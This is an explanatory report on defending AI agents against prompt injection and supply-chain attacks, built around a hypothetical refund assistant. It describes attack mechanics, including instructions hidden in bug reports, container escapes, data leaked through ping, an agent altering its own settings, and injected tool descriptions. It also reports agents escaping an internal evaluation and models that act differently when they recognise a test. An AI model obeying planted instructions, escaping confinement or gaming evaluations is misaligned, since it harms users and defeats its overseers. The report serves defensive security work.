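CAISI staff repeated attacks with five different injection tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, the chance of all 25 failing would have been less than one in a billion, and the average would have been almost exactly 100%. Some cases must therefore have been much harder than others. A formula that treats attempts as independent and equally likely to succeed can overstate how much repetition helps an attacker, but a rate based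 on single attempts still understates the danger.

The number of tests also matters when every attack fails. Suppose the retailer's testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The result is good evidence that the rate is below 1%, but weak evidence that it is far below. If the true rate were 0.5%, the testers would still have a 22% chance of seeing no successes, and an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

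If n tests produce no successful attack, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate is about 3/n, by a shortcut called the rule of three. That is 1% for 300 tests, and the retailer would need about 3,000 such tests to bring it down to 0.1%. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in the 129 browser scenarios, so the upper end is about 2.3% of similar scenarios.

This calculation applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. CAISI could have repeated the old attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet thousands of times and measured their 11% success rate precisely without learning that a new attack would work 81% of the time.

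### Testing the whole deployment

A benchmark tests a model with simulated tools, whereas the retailer's assistant has a real refund tool, a credential and access to customer records. The same model can do very well in one setting and badly in another. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

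A security score also depends on whether the model was tested with safeguards. In browser tests with an adaptive attacker, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 8.0% for Opus 4.5 on its own and 1.4% with its improved safeguards. A retailer that rents a model and writes its own software shouldn't assume it gets the lower rate.

A penetration test, in which a company authorises testers to break into its system, covers much more than the model. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues carried out two on commercial agent products in 2025 and describe them in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026).

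The first product was an assistant that helps programmers fix bugs. Anyone who could file a bug report could write text for the assistant to read, but it started work only when the project's owner tagged the report. The developers treated the tag as consent to everything the assistant then did. Eykholt and colleagues hid instructions in a report with formatting that made them invisible on the web page but not to the model, so the owner could approve an attack without seeing it.

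The agent could run only commands from an approved list, but some of those commands could start other programs. The testers used these commands to take control of the container, the supposedly isolated space on the server where the agent ran. From there they could connect to an outside computer and reach storage that held copies of other projects' code. The company's monitoring raised no alarm because the activity came from a trusted internal service.

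A benchmark would count all this as one successful injection. Without the other faults, the injection would have led to a bad suggestion for fixing a bug, rather than the possible theft of many customers' code. The company can fix those faults without a better model, by isolating the container properly, blocking outgoing connections and limiting which projects the agent can open.

The second product let customers build their own agents and add tools to them. A debugging page ran customers' code directly on the company's servers without involving the model, so even a model that resisted every injection would not have prevented this. Files also remained on the server between sessions, so one customer might find another's data.

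Two products are too few to show how common such faults are, and the testers read the first product's source code to speed up their work. But Eykholt and colleagues note that most of these weaknesses are familiar from older software, so experienced testers know where to look. At the retailer, they would probably start by checking whether the assistant can refund an order that doesn't belong to the sender, and what else its credential gives access to.

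### Damage, new attacks and recognisable tests

An attack success rate usually counts every success equally. The 57% in CAISI's experiment was an average across five injection tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's five largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. CAISI points out that mass data theft deserves attention even if it rarely succeeds, and that running a malicious program was serious and often succeeded.

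The retailer's score could improve while its losses grow. Suppose that, out of 1,000 hostile emails, 18 make the assistant write something rude and two each make it refund $200 to a stranger. The attack success rate is 2%, and the loss is $400. If a new version is rude in four cases and makes the refund in eight, the rate falls to 1.2%, but the loss rises to $1,600.

Scores also go out of date as people invent new attacks. PromptArmor, a security company with a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses, says its *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If the claim is right, different tests revealed weaknesses that no other known benchmark had found. Because new attacks keep appearing, Dziemian and colleagues plan to update their results every quarter.

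A model may also behave differently when its context looks like a test. AgentDojo's data is invented, and one of its example attacks is an instruction to email an address at "evil.com". A model that has learned to resist such obvious examples might still obey a plausible message from a supplier, so its score would overstate its security. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, has urged NIST to support better methods for handling models' awareness that they are being evaluated. Dziemian and colleagues suspect a related problem in their own results. Attacks on coding agents succeeded less often than others, perhaps because those scenarios resembled the models' safety training. The retailer could make its tests harder to recognise by planting attacks in real customer emails with the personal details removed.

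### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks are most useful for comparing two versions of a model under the same conditions. On the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, attackers with 100 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 about 9.6% of the time, compared with 6.0% for the older Opus 4.7. The blog cozypet noted that Anthropic's own summary acknowledged this decline in robustness. A retailer about to upgrade its assistant would want to know this, though neither number predicts how many attacks would succeed in its inbox. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also recommends comparing models to help users choose, since attack success rates differed sharply and more capable models weren't always safer.

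A bad result is also more informative than a good one. If an old, published attack still works, the retailer knows it has a problem. Whenever it changes the model, the instructions or a tool, it could run a saved set of a few hundred such attacks, along with ordinary requests to check that the assistant still does its job.

A report that described the attackers and the whole system would be more useful than a single score. The retailer might report that five testers spent 40 hours each on the assistant in December and knew how its filter worked. They used the real refund tool, connected to a copy of the payment system, and tried 25 kinds of fraud with up to 100 emails for each. Two kinds produced a refund on a stranger's order, the first after 61 emails. Each success cost $200, the testers could repeat it at will, and staff noticed after 20 minutes. In the same week, the assistant handled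 970 of 1,000 ordinary requests correctly. The report would also list what the testers hadn't tried, such as attacks hidden in outside sellers' product pages, and give the date of the next test.

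## Can application security contain a model that can be fooled?

No test can prove that a model will resist every attack, so the retailer also has to plan for an attack that succeeds. Programmers have already solved a similar problem with databases.

### SQL injection and the missing boundary

Suppose the retailer's website has a box for order numbers, and a program pastes whatever the customer types into a database query. Typing 4417 produces this:

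```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE number = '4417'
```

The quotation marks show the database where the customer's text begins and ends. But customers can type quotation marks too, and someone who enters `' OR '1'='1` gets a different query:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE number = '' OR '1'='1'
```

One always equals one, so the condition is true for every row and the database returns everybody's orders. Programmers prevent this with a parameter, shown here as a question mark:

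```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE number = ?
```

The database works out the structure of the query before it fills in the customer's text as a value, so the programmer doesn't need to predict what attackers will type. If the text is `' OR '1'='1`, the database looks for an order with exactly that number and finds none.

A language model has no equivalent of that question mark, because instructions and data reach it as one stream of text. Developers can mark the email as data or train the model to give it less weight, but Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks beat defences of both kinds.

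David C considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection with SQL injection, because the comparison leads developers to expect an equally complete fix. SQL injection became rare only after a decade of breaches pushed the industry towards safer defaults, and a similar wave of breaches could follow if companies add models to everything without planning for prompt injection. David C suggests thinking of a model as an "inherently confusable deputy" instead.

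### Hardy's compiler

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a mishap about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare had allowed it to write there. The same directory contained the billing records.

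One user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The user did not have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the bills.

The code that wrote the output was correct, but the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and Tymshare, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Making the compiler refuse the name of the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

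Hardy's solution was a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but could give it one for the billing file only if the user already had that capability.

In the refund assistant, the message "Refund order 1182" plays the same role as the name of the billing file at Tymshare. The customer can't refund a stranger's order, but the assistant can, so the customer only has to name the order. The software could prevent this by looking up the sender's own orders and giving the refund tool access only to those.

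A model is a harder deputy to manage than a compiler, because an attacker's text can change the action it takes as well as the file or order it acts on. David C therefore argues that developers can only reduce the risk, and should assume that an attacker may gain direct use of every tool the model has. If the business couldn't tolerate the result, a model may be the wrong choice for the job. David C also favors a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a customer's email could then do only what that customer could do on the website.

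### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia, several universities and two security organisations, proposes treating a model the way an operating system treats a program. An operating system limits what a program can reach, in case the program is hostile. Security then depends on a "trusted computing base", the parts that must work correctly. These include the security policy and the code that enforces it, but not the model.

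The central part is a reference monitor, which checks every requested action against the policy and can't be bypassed by the model. At the retailer, this could be a short program between the model and the payment system. Before each refund, it would check that the order belongs to the sender's account, that it hasn't already been refunded, and that the amount exceeds neither the price paid nor $200. The program would block a $200 refund for the $62 kettle no matter how the hidden instruction requesting it was worded, but it wouldn't catch a customer who lied about the crack, because the records don't show the kettle's condition.

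The monitor has to cover every route to the same harm. If the assistant can also issue gift vouchers through a tool that the monitor doesn't check, an attacker will ask for vouchers.

The model's output needs checking even when it is only text, because other programs process it. In an attack on DeepSeek's chat service, text from the model ran as code in the user's browser and exposed the token that kept the user signed in. In another attack, Microsoft's Copilot put private data in a link, and the data went to the attacker when the user clicked it. Application security has long had remedies for such problems. The retailer can display the model's replies as plain text, remove links to unfamiliar sites, and pass any values to the database as parameters.

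A sandbox closes off other routes by limiting which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. The refund assistant does not need to run commands on the server or contact any website except the retailer's own services.

### How CaMeL would handle the kettle

A monitor that checks refunds doesn't stop an injected instruction from redirecting the rest of the assistant's work. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues designed in 2025, goes further by separating the model that plans from the model that reads, building on a proposal Willison made in 2023. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works. The refund assistant could use CaMeL as follows.

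CaMeL assumes the user is honest and that outside content may be hostile. The retailer's customers are outsiders, so the trusted request must come from the retailer: "Read the new email. If it reports a damaged item, refund the order and confirm this to the customer."

**Plan.** A privileged model receives this request and a description of the tools, but never the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which might look like this:

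```
email = read_email()
claim = ask_reader("Which order? Is the item damaged?", email)
order = get_order(claim.order_number)
if claim.damaged:
    refund(order.number, order.price)
    send_reply(email.sender, "We have refunded your order.")
```

A second, quarantined model reads the email and returns the order number and whether the item is damaged. It has no tools. Hidden text in the email can make it return a wrong value but cannot add a line to the program.

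**Policy check.** An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a small function that allows or refuses the call. Suppose hidden text makes the second model return order 1182, which doesn't belong to the sender. The plan is still intact but its data is wrong, and separating the two models doesn't prevent that. A policy that compares the order's owner with the sender would refuse the refund.

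**Action.** If the policy allows the call, the interpreter sends the refund to the payment system. The hidden demand for $200 has no effect because the plan takes the amount from the order record.

CaMeL checks its policies against one tool call at a time. The retailer might also want every rejected claim to reach a human clerk, but checking individual calls can't reveal that the assistant failed to forward one. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore convert the plan into a map of all the steps it could take and check the map against such rules before any tool runs. If a plan fails the check, the model gets an example of the failure and tries to repair the plan. The map simplifies loops, so this method can reject some safe plans.

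### What CaMeL prevents and what it costs

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested CaMeL on five models. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents directed by another agent, and ran 949 attack cases on each model. The average attack success rate fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with it, even though they had configured no policies.

Most of that improvement came from two older models. The success rate of attacks on GPT-4.1 fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, but GPT-5.5 had resisted every attack without any help, so a fixed set of attacks can no longer show much benefit for the strongest models. CaMeL has the advantage that it doesn't rely on the model to recognise an attack. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found it the most effective of ten defences overall in tests that included adaptive attacks.

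Every attack that still worked in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test passed from one agent to another. For example, one agent copied text from a website into its instructions to a messaging agent, which treated that text as trusted. When the researchers changed the system to send data separately from instructions, no attacks succeeded. The retailer would have the same weakness if its assistant summarized each email and sent the summary to a billing agent as an instruction.

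CaMeL also makes agents less useful. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, it reduced the share that agents completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models. This is partly because the planning model must write code to handle a tool's output before any output exists. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add detailed descriptions of each tool's output format to get reasonable results.

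Those figures also come from tests without policies, and the retailer needs a policy to stop the refund on order 1182. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves its utility on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The full design may therefore lose considerably more than 13 points on varied work. A retailer that handles the same few kinds of request could write and test its plans in advance, and would probably lose less.

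Garby and colleagues also found gaps in how CaMeL tracks secrets. For instance, a program can reveal a secret by skipping a step, but CaMeL updates its records only for the steps that run. They built an alternative with machine-checked proofs of its security properties. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

CaMeL also uses more computation. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), 17 tasks on a simulated desktop cost $5.40 in model fees with CaMeL, which was allowed up to five attempts at each task, and $76.07 with FIDES, another design that tracks data. At about 32 cents a task, CaMeL would be affordable for handling a $62 refund but expensive for answering a question about opening hours.

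### Simpler patterns

Many assistants don't need a model that writes programs. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs, including the one behind CaMeL. They share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action.

The strictest is the action-selector, in which the model only matches a request to an item on a fixed list, such as "send a link to the customer's last order", and never processes the result. At worst, an attacker can make it choose the wrong item. This suits the furniture retailer's chatbot in one of the paper's case studies, but a customer with an unusual problem gets no help. A refund could safely be on the list only if the code behind it checked who owned the order.

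In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model commits to a series of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. Malicious instructions in a calendar entry can't add a third step or change the recipient, but they can change the email's text. At the retailer, the same weakness could put a stranger's order number into a planned refund, so this pattern still needs a monitor.

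The map-reduce pattern is useful for processing many documents. Suppose the retailer wants to know how many of last month's 3,000 emails reported cracked kettles. A separate copy of the model reads each email and may answer only yes or no, and ordinary code adds up the answers. A hostile email can cause a wrong answer about itself but can't affect the answers about the other 2,999. The pattern doesn't work when the result depends on comparing the emails with each other.

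The refund assistant could sensibly combine a fixed plan, a quarantined model that extracts the order number and the complaint, and a monitor on the refund tool. The model could then no longer depart from the plan, but the retailer may not want that flexibility where payments are involved.

### Eleven attacks and the principles they broke

Besides least privilege, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies four principles to eleven attacks that security researchers demonstrated on real products:

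- Tamper resistance keeps attackers from changing the trusted parts, including settings.
- Complete mediation means that the monitor checks every request.
- Secure information flow keeps sensitive data away from untrusted places.
- The "human weak link" principle requires designers to allow for people who approve the wrong thing or configure a system badly.

According to the paper, all eleven attacks broke secure information flow. For three of them (SpAIware, AgentFlayer and the one on ChatGPT Operator), the paper's summary and detailed discussion differ on which other principles those attacks broke. The table includes the principles named in either.

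| Attack | What the agent did | Other principles broken |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | Put private data into a link | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| ChatGPT memory (SpAIware) | Stored hostile instructions and kept leaking later conversations | Least privilege, tamper resistance |
| DeepSeek | Produced code that ran in the user's browser | Complete mediation |
| Terminal DiLLMa | Produced control codes that the user's terminal carried out | Complete mediation |
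| ChatGPT Operator | Copied personal details from one site to another | Human weak link |
| Claude Code | Leaked secrets through a permitted network command | Least privilege |
| Cursor (AgentFlayer) | Leaked secrets after reading a support ticket | Least privilege, complete mediation, tamper resistance |
| Devin, open ports | Made its files public on the internet | Least privilege |
| Devin, secrets | Sent stored keys to an outside server | Least privilege |
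| Amp | Changed its own settings to allow unapproved commands | Tamper resistance |
| AI ClickFix | Followed a web page's directions to run a command | Least privilege, human weak link |

The Claude Code case shows that a small gap in controls can be enough to leak data. Anthropic required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but not for `ping`, which checks whether another computer responds. `ping` could send data out just by looking up the other computer's address.

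The analysis makes a good case that familiar remedies would have helped. For example, Amp's developers could have stopped the agent from changing the settings file. But it is weak evidence about how often each principle fails, since ten of the eleven attacks come from one researcher, Johann Rehberger. The finding about information flow is also less striking than it looks, because the paper counts both secrets flowing out and hostile instructions flowing in under the same principle, and nearly every prompt injection involves one or the other. For several of the attacks, including the one on ChatGPT Operator, the paper describes building its recommended defence as still an open problem.

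### Testing agents like operating systems

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) extended and tested the comparison with operating systems in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. They treat the model as an untrusted user, the software around it as the kernel (the core that controls access to everything else), and tools as the requests a program makes to the kernel.

The researchers chose four open-source agents that run on a user's own computer. OpenClaw is the best known and has broad access to files and accounts. IronClaw is a rewrite designed mainly for security, Nanobot has a deliberately small codebase, and Nvidia's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container. The attackers could send the agent messages or supply a malicious add-on. The researchers restored a clean copy of the system before each attack and recorded events at the operating-system level, so they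 didn't have to trust the agent's own report of what it did.

All 16 attacks worked on OpenClaw, 11 worked on NemoClaw, and seven each worked on IronClaw and Nanobot. Four of the attacks didn't apply to IronClaw, partly because it has fewer features. None of the agents stopped a user from obtaining a secret that another user had given the agent, or from making the agent message a stranger. Leaking secrets between users would be a serious problem for a retailer whose customers all share one assistant.

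Pirch and colleagues conclude that sandboxes and network filters transfer to agents almost unchanged. Isolating programs from each other takes more work to adapt. An operating system gives each program its own memory, but all four agents put the results of every tool into one shared context. They suggest giving each tool call a fresh context that contains only what it needs. Operating systems can also mark memory as data so that the processor will not run it, but models have no reliable equivalent, for the same reason they have no equivalent of SQL parameters.

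The main tests used one open-weight model, Qwen3.5. When the researchers switched to GPT-5.5, only five of the 16 attacks worked on OpenClaw, though they hadn't adapted the attacks to the new model. On IronClaw, six of the seven still worked. The better model helped, but mostly on OpenClaw, where the software offered little protection.

### Can anyone write the rules?

A monitor can only be as effective as the policy it enforces. The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can list its permissions in advance, but a general-purpose agent gets a new task with every request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls for software that translates natural-language instructions into formal rules, but acknowledges that nobody can yet verify such a translation. A rule like "do not share sensitive data" depends on what counts as sensitive, which changes with the situation. If another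 language model writes the policy, its mistakes become part of the trusted code.

The retailer has an easier task, because its staff can write the refund policy once and review it. But a rule such as "refund damaged items unless the customer is abusing the policy" still leaves a programmer to decide what counts as abuse. The $200 limit is easy to enforce, but a person or a fraud system has to judge whether a customer is abusing the policy.

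The loss of usefulness also depends on the task. Ma and colleagues sorted requests by how much they left to outside content. When users named no action, as in "do all the tasks on my to-do list" with a web address, an old attack succeeded 87.5% of the time on an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, compared with 43.3% to 63.9% for more specific requests. Defences that restricted the agent's actions did much better on the vague requests. They often did so by allowing it only to read, which is safe but prevents it from doing the tasks on the list.

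Some restrictions have a fairly small effect on usefulness. In Ma and colleagues' tests, Progent, which limits tool calls to those that fit the user's request, reduced task completion by at most seven points, while a defence called DRIFT reduced it by as many as 25. Attacks against Progent succeeded no more than 11% of the time in any category of request. Progent will be a better choice than CaMeL for many companies, as long as an occasional successful attack wouldn't be a disaster.

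Asking a person to approve each action keeps the agent more flexible, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired reviewers approve unsafe actions. They also doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety guarantees with current language models. The retailer can avoid this problem by building a narrow agent, but that option isn't open to a company selling a general-purpose assistant.

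### Can confinement hold a capable model?

A more capable model may also find holes in the software meant to confine it, even without an attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI agents running with some safeguards switched off escaped the restrictions of an internal evaluation. They compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that this doesn't show that confinement is useless. It says the protections failed because they didn't cover indirect routes through shared services, so the incident violated the principles of complete mediation, secure information flow and least privilege. The paper also argues that explicit rules have an advantage over training. If enforcement works and developers narrow the set of permitted actions, everything the old rules blocked stays blocked, which retraining a model doesn't guarantee.

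Engineers can use the diagnosis to close the routes it identifies. It is less convincing as a defence of confinement, because almost any escape can be explained afterwards as a failure to apply the principles fully. In practice, developers need to find the gaps before a capable model does, which the paper concedes is difficult when confinement relies on large, general-purpose services.

How well application security can contain a model depends heavily on the size of the system around it. One person can read every line of a monitor that makes a few checks before a refund. An agent that writes software may need internet access, a command line and dozens of shared services, and a mistake in any of them could let the agent escape its restrictions.

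## How do supply chain checks and flaw reporting apply to models?

Even a refund monitor short enough for one person to read depends on software that strangers wrote. The software supply chain is everyone whose code ends up in a product, and the tools that build and deliver that code. The refund assistant might use 20 packages directly, and those might depend on 200 more. An attacker who alters one of them may be able to steal the assistant's credentials without sending it an email.

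### What AI adds

Many developers save models with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of steps for rebuilding the objects, and a step can call almost any Python function. Loading a downloaded model can therefore run an attacker's code before the model processes any input. *DITTO* (2026), a paper that presents a new scanner for pickle files, found such files in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created over the past year. Most of these files may well be harmless.

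AI products also use new kinds of packages, such as gateways, which pass requests from a company's applications to several model suppliers and usually hold the access keys for all of them. Attackers compromised LiteLLM, one of the most popular gateways, twice in 2026.

A tool server is a program that offers tools to an agent, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced. A flaw in a software kit for building these servers can spread to products that use the kit. In April 2026 a security company reported that part of Anthropic's MCP kit would run any command it received. LiteLLM had to fix the resulting flaw in its gateway, although only someone with a valid LiteLLM key could have exploited it.

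Add-ons for agents carry a risk that ordinary packages don't, because the software puts each tool's description into the context so that the model can tell when to use the tool. If the retailer installs an add-on that prints return labels, its description could include an instruction to send the customer's full order history with every request. The model may follow that instruction, and a scanner that looks for malicious code will find none. If the add-on runs on its maker's computers, the maker can also change the description after the retailer has approved it.

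### What each check proves

In March 2026, attackers obtained LiteLLM's publishing token through a compromised copy of Trivy, a security scanner. They published versions of LiteLLM that collected passwords and keys from the computers that installed them. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) records more than 119,000 downloads of these versions in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, blocked them. The OECD entry *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated, reports more than 2,500 affected organisations.

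LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, or about 258,000 in that period. So nearly half took whatever version was newest. The rest were probably **pinned**, meaning the developers had named the exact version they wanted.

A version name can be changed to point to different code. In the attack on Trivy, the attackers pointed 76 of 77 version labels for one component at malicious code, according to The CyberSec Guru's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*, so anyone who requested an old version by its label could get the malicious code instead. A lock file avoids this by recording a hash as well as the version. The hash is a short string computed from the file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash proves that the retailer is getting the same file as before, but not that the original file was safe.

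PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that blocks any version published within, say, the last three days. This would have blocked the malicious versions in the March attack, since PyPI removed them within hours. A cooldown works only because other people examine new releases in the meantime.

A publisher creates a **signature** for a file using a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. After the March attack, LiteLLM started signing its Docker images (packaged copies of the program). Dholakia writes in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* that the purpose was to let users verify that the images came from LiteLLM.

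On 21 October, LiteLLM's own release system built, signed and published a malicious version. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a file containing a master key, which staff had accidentally made public in May. Staff removed the file but never revoked the key. The key gave the attacker access to an experimental agent platform, where the attacker found a token with full control of LiteLLM's code. The platform only needed permission to propose changes, so a narrower token would have limited the damage.

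Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of publication, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could run. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

A user who checked the signature in October would have correctly learned that the release came from LiteLLM. In November LiteLLM stopped using a stored signing key. That removes one thing an attacker could steal but wouldn't have stopped an attacker who controlled the release system.

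The same limit applies to models. A signature on a weights file can show which laboratory published it and that nobody has altered it since. It can't show how the model behaves, and signing doesn't remove a backdoor already in the weights.

A **safe file format** lets the retailer open a model file without running code. Safetensors, for example, stores only the model's numbers and labels describing them. Some models also need custom code from the same repository, which the format can't make safe. If the retailer has to use a pickle file, it can scan the file first, as Hugging Face does. But scanners sometimes interpret a file differently from the program that loads it, which lets malicious files through. Legitimate models also call functions while loading, so *DITTO*'s scanner is designed to assess each call in context.

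A **bill of materials** is a list of a product's components and their versions. For an AI system, it should include the model, the datasets used for fine-tuning, the tool servers and the add-ons. The retailer can use the list to check quickly whether a newly discovered problem affects it, though the list doesn't prove that any component is safe. When attackers published a malicious version of Mistral AI's Python package in May 2026, LiteLLM could reassure its users because it didn't install that package. A company without a list would have had to search every server for it.

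These checks work best on files that the retailer downloads. If the retailer rents its model, the supplier can replace the weights at any time, and the retailer has no file to compare. It can ask for a fixed model version and rerun its saved attacks to look for changes. If it uses a remote tool server, it can store the approved tool descriptions and block any that change, but it would still have to treat the server's answers as untrusted.

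### A report that went unanswered

Some flaws are in the genuine product and need to be reported to its maker. In December 2025, the makers of Cline, a programming assistant, set up an agent to sort bug reports filed on GitHub. The agent could run commands, and anyone with a GitHub account could file a report. A prompt injection in a report could therefore let an attacker reach the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline.

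Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported this privately on 1 January 2026. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the company didn't act until Khan made the flaw public on 9 February, 39 days later. It then removed the agent within 30 minutes. But it deleted the wrong publishing token while replacing its credentials, and the management page it used to check its work didn't list the exposed token.

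On 17 February, someone used that token to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, the general-purpose agent from Pirch and colleagues' tests. It was available for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) puts downloads at roughly 4,000. Cline calls the addition of OpenClaw benign because it is a legitimate program. That seems generous, since OpenClaw did badly in those tests and these users hadn't asked for it. Still, the person who published it could have used the same token to distribute something much worse.

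Cline needed both an agent that couldn't run commands and someone to read security reports. It has since started setting up a formal process for handling those reports, with response deadlines, and it now tests whether deleted credentials have stopped working.

### When does a flaw get an identifier?

After about 50 years of software, companies expect it to have flaws. Security teams refer to known flaws by CVE identifiers, such as CVE-2026-42208, so that suppliers, scanners and customers all use the same name for the same flaw. Authorised organisations assign the identifiers, and many of these organisations are suppliers that cover their own products.

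The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also refers to violations of an explicit or implicit security policy. If the supplier decides its product has a vulnerability, other organisations should normally agree.

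Prompt injection can qualify as a reportable flaw. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page includes a record for a prompt injection flaw in GitLab, a platform for storing code. The record lists the affected version ranges, which end just before 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2, so customers can check whether they need to update.

A model's tendency to obey hostile text is harder to record this way. If a model follows a planted instruction in 1% of attempts and its successor does so in 0.5%, it is unclear whether the flaw has been fixed, because there is no agreed rate below which it counts as fixed. The supplier may also fail to reproduce the flaw. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, a supplier who tries the attack 20 times has an 82% chance of never seeing it succeed. A useful report would therefore include the number of attempts and successes, the exact model version and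 its settings.

The CVE rules also say that bypassing an "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation technique should not normally count as a vulnerability. Prompt filters and safety training seem to fit that description. The rules make an exception for specific faults in a technique's implementation. For example, if a filter skipped everything after the first 500 words of an email, that fault could qualify because the developer could identify and correct it, but a new phrase that happened to score low on the filter probably wouldn't.

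The CVE Board has discussed a draft guide to which AI problems should get CVE identifiers. The working group behind it found that most problems arise in applications, not in models. NVIDIA similarly argues that a model is behaving as expected when an attacker extracts its training data, so the remedies belong in the surrounding system. But one remedy it proposes is differential privacy, which developers usually apply by adding noise during training. That changes the model itself, so the line between model and system is less clear than NVIDIA suggests.

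Zafran, a security vendor, argues that the lack of identifiers for such tendencies delays their repair after discovery. A company that rents a model might never hear that researchers have found a reliable attack on it. Yet giving each wording of a successful attack its own CVE identifier would produce an endless list with no fixed version to install. A separate register of attack methods, listing the models tested and the success rates, would probably help more.

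### Scoring severity

Many CVE records also have a severity score from 0 to 10, calculated with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 3.1, which many organisations still use, the score for a flaw whose effects stay within one component is the sum of two numbers:

exploitability = 8.22 × route × complexity × privileges × user action

impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − c)(1 − i)(1 − a))

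Here c, i and a are the scores for harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Suppose the retailer had bought its refund assistant as a finished product, and a hidden instruction could make it pay out money. The attack works over the internet (0.85) and has low complexity (0.77). It requires no account privileges (0.85) and no action by another user (0.85), so exploitability is 3.89. If the assessor rates the harm to integrity as high (0.56) and the other two as zero, impact is 3.60. The total is 7.48, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5.

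The formula has no term for the success rate. An assessor could rate an unreliable attack "high complexity", which replaces 0.77 with 0.44 and lowers the score to 5.9. But complexity has only two settings, so an attack that works half the time could get the same score as one that works once in 10,000 attempts. The retailer would also want to know how cheaply an attacker can try again and how much money it would lose each time an attack succeeds.

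Another scheme, SSVC, uses categories to help a company decide what to do. For the GitLab flaw, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation and judged that attackers couldn't automate the attack, but it rated the technical impact as total. These judgements suit AI flaws somewhat better because an assessor can make them without knowing an exact probability.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues for a standard way to rate jailbreaks, because developers will never eliminate them and need to decide which to deal with first. The scale would have to distinguish a jailbreak that gets a model to write a rude poem from one that gets it to answer nearly every question about making a weapon. It would also need regular updates as models become more capable.

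### What can a supplier do about it?

CVE-2026-42208 is an ordinary flaw in an AI product, LiteLLM. It allowed SQL injection in the code that checks access keys in versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. Version 1.83.7 and later include the fix. The update might break something else, but a tester can check the fix by trying the old attack and inspecting the changed lines.

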